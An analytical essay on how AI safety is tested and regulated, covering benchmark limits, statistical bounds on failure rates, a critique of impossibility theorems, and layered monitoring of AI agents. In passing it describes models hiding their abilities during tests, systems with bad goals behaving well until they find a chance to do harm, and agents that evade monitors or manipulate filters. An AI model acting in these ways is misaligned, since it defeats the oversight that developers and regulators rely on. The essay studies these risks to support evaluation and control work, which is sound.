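The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, agree to define measurable tiers of risk in advance and to leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their assessments and safeguards. They do not have to prove that a model will never cause harm. Their tests must be reproducible, and the results must be valid both in the test setting and as evidence about real use. The tests must also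 try to draw out the model's full abilities, allowing for the chance that it hides them. The code also calls for open-ended testing, outside evaluators in most cases, and monitoring after release.

These are sensible requirements, but developers choose their own thresholds, and no test can fully establish that results will carry over to real use. *Beyond Benchmarks: On The False Promise of AI Regulation* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this second problem undermines the whole approach. The paper came out before the final code and criticised earlier efforts, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, for demanding "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" without saying what these would be.

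Stanovsky and colleagues compare AI tests with crash tests. American cars have to protect their occupants in a crash at 35 miles per hour. By Newton's second law, a slower crash involves less force, so a car that passes should also protect people at lower speeds. Deep learning has no theory that lets regulators extend test results to untested cases in this way. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a short list of safe and dangerous requests. By chance, all the dangerous ones contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A toy that refuses requests containing "help" and answers all others gets a perfect score, but it will answer a child who asks for "instructions for building a bomb".

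Safety evaluations of AI models face the quus problem, because a finite set of test results is consistent with different rules that diverge on untested cases. Crash tests for cars also depend on an assumption about untested cases, and that assumption has sometimes been wrong. In the 1990s, airbags killed children and small adults in low-speed crashes that they would probably have survived otherwise. Engineers learned about this partly from accidents on the road.

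Testing a large random sample of the requests that children really make would let testers put an upper bound on the toy's failure rate for such requests, even if nobody understood the toy. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. Drug trials, their other example of successful regulation, rely heavily on the same kind of statistics.

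One proposal would require a human to approve the decisions of high-risk systems, and would ask developers of low-risk systems to name the likely failures and warn users that nobody can fully prevent them. Human approval also fails some of the time. The reviewers of DeepMind's case note that people who check automated systems come to trust them too much, get tired of alerts and run short of time. A regulator who relies on human approval therefore needs to measure how often the humans miss a bad decision.

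### Benchmarks that state their scope

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only for risks defined in advance and only 34 per cent explicitly specified which risks they covered. Two of its recommendations would make it harder to read too much into a score. The first is that every benchmark should list its blind spots. The second is to call a result an "observed frequency" instead of a "probability", because it describes the prompts in the benchmark, not the inputs users will send.

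To get closer to real use, they multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 95.1 per cent of benchmark requests about hate or toxicity and 84.8 per cent of those about sexual content. Sexual content was also about 40 times as common in real conversations. By their formula, about 0.007 per cent of all queries would be hateful or toxic requests that the model answers, and about 0.9 per cent would be sexual ones.

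Yu and colleagues report about 0.12 per cent for sexual content and 1.15 per cent for violence and extremism. Their own formula instead gives 0.9 and 0.15 per cent, so their table puts the two categories in the wrong order. The method also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark requests in the same category. It is a rough way to decide which failures deserve attention first, and cannot replace a random sample of real use.

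Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, ask whether a test result is enough to settle a decision. Let E(s) be the evidence that a benchmark gives about a system s, and D(s) the right decision about it, such as whether to deploy it. The benchmark settles the decision exactly when some rule φ gives

D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every possible system s.

This fails if two possible systems would produce the same evidence but require different decisions, as with the flawless system and its faulty near-copy in the hidden-failure argument. Mansouri and Arai therefore want a benchmark report to state which decision the score supports, how many cases remain ambiguous and what it would take to resolve them.

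Mansouri and Arai's experiments concern chemicals, materials and image classifiers, but one is relevant to the debate about guarantees. They used seven laboratory tests of chemical compounds to predict the result of an eighth. In 97.9 per cent of cases, compounds with identical results on the seven tests differed on the eighth. Yet predicting the more common result for each pattern was wrong only 1.19 per cent of the time. The error rate was low mostly because one result on the eighth test was rare, so always predicting the other would have done almost as well. To cut the error to 0.027 per cent, they had to run the eighth test on more than 99 per cent of the compounds. The error rate can therefore be low even when the evidence settles almost nothing with certainty, and whether it is low enough depends on how much harm an error would do.

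### Does impossibility of proof make safety impossible?

Some writers make the opposite mistake and conclude from worst-case theorems that nobody can build a safe and highly capable AI system. *The Alignment Trap*, by Jasper Yao (2025), is a clear example. (The principle used in the hidden-failure proof comes from a different Yao, Andrew.) One of the paper's theorems restates the hidden-failure argument that, for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and fails catastrophically on another input. The theorem doesn't show that developers are likely to produce such a system.

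Another theorem shows that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, which means that no known method can always do it in a reasonable time. Jasper Yao extends this result to systems that are allowed to fail on a small fraction ε of inputs, provided that ε is smaller than the lowest failure rate a flawed system can have. Yao then says that society will require powerful systems to fail at most one time in a billion, and that verification is intractable at that rate.

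That step fails. If inputs are n bits long and equally likely, the lowest possible failure rate above zero is 1/2^n. This is larger than one in a billion only when n is 29 or less, and a tester making a billion queries a second could then try every input in about half a second. For longer inputs, a tolerance of one in a billion lies outside the theorem's range. By the rule of three, three billion random tests without a failure would support a bound of one in a billion on the failure rate, whatever the input length, so the number of tests needed does not grow exponentially with the size of the system.

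The paper also claims that a network with randomly chosen weights has zero probability of being safe. This is not true in general. Suppose a system outputs wx + b for an input x between 0 and 1, and the rule is that the output never falls below 0. The system is safe whenever b and w + b are both at least 0. If w and b are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, that happens 37.5 per cent of the time. In Yao's own experiment with 50,000 random systems, 0.372 per cent met the safety threshold, a small share but not zero. In any case, developers do not pick weights at random.

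These steps depend on the paper's assumption that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that it causes no catastrophe on any input. By that standard airliners are unsafe too, because nobody has proved that one will never crash, even though the paper calls commercial aviation humanity's best safety-critical system.

Jasper Yao defends the worst-case standard by arguing that advanced AI differs from other technology because a capable system with bad goals would look for the rare situations in which it could do harm, and might behave well until it found one. One failure could also be irreversible. These are serious reasons not to rely on an average over ordinary inputs. But whether a particular system has such goals and abilities is a factual question that the complexity theorems do not settle. Großmann cites the paper to support the view that alignment is not solvable, but accepts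 that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, and still regards alignment as an important way to control risk.

### Deployment without a universal guarantee

Jasper Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, with a failure rate of one in a billion, would cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days. This treats every bad decision as a catastrophe. Usually other things have to go wrong as well. Suppose that a model attempts a dangerous action (A), an automatic monitor misses it (M), and a later review also misses it before the damage is done (R). The probability of harm on a given task is

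P(A) × P(M given A) × P(R given A and M).

If the model attempts such an action on fewer than one task in 10,000, the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of attempts, and the review misses fewer than 10 per cent of those that get past the monitor, the probability of harm per task is below one in 10 million. Supporting each of these bounds with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 tasks with no attempts, 299 attempts with none missed by the monitor, and 29 attempts that got past the monitor with none missed by the review. Confidence in all three bounds together would be at least 85 per cent. Testing the whole system directly for a one-in-10-million rate would take about 30 million tasks with no harm.

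The formula does not assume that the layers fail independently, but the review has to be tested on attempts that the monitor missed, which may be the hardest to spot. Real attempts are rare, so testers usually plant artificial ones, which may be easier to detect. Großmann cites studies in which monitoring became less reliable when AI agents knew about it and filters did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated an agent's context. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring matter for the same reason. If the monitor misses half of all attempts instead of 1 per cent, the bound on harm in this example becomes 50 times worse.

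Monitoring after release also provides evidence that earlier tests cannot, because the inputs come from real use. A developer can start with a few users and add more only while the record stays good. After 10 million tasks without a serious failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about three in 10 million, so the next million tasks should produce at most 0.3 failures on average if conditions stay the same. The developer can also withdraw the model when a failure appears, which limits how often a hidden fault can do damage.

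Learning from failures works well when people can notice and reverse them. Developers can treat a mistaken refund or a crashed server as a lesson, but not a pandemic or a permanent loss of control. In its risk report, Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" for harm from unknown misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour. For irreversible failures, a developer has to show before release that the model lacks the ability to cause them or that something outside the model will stop it, and has to show this again for each more capable model.
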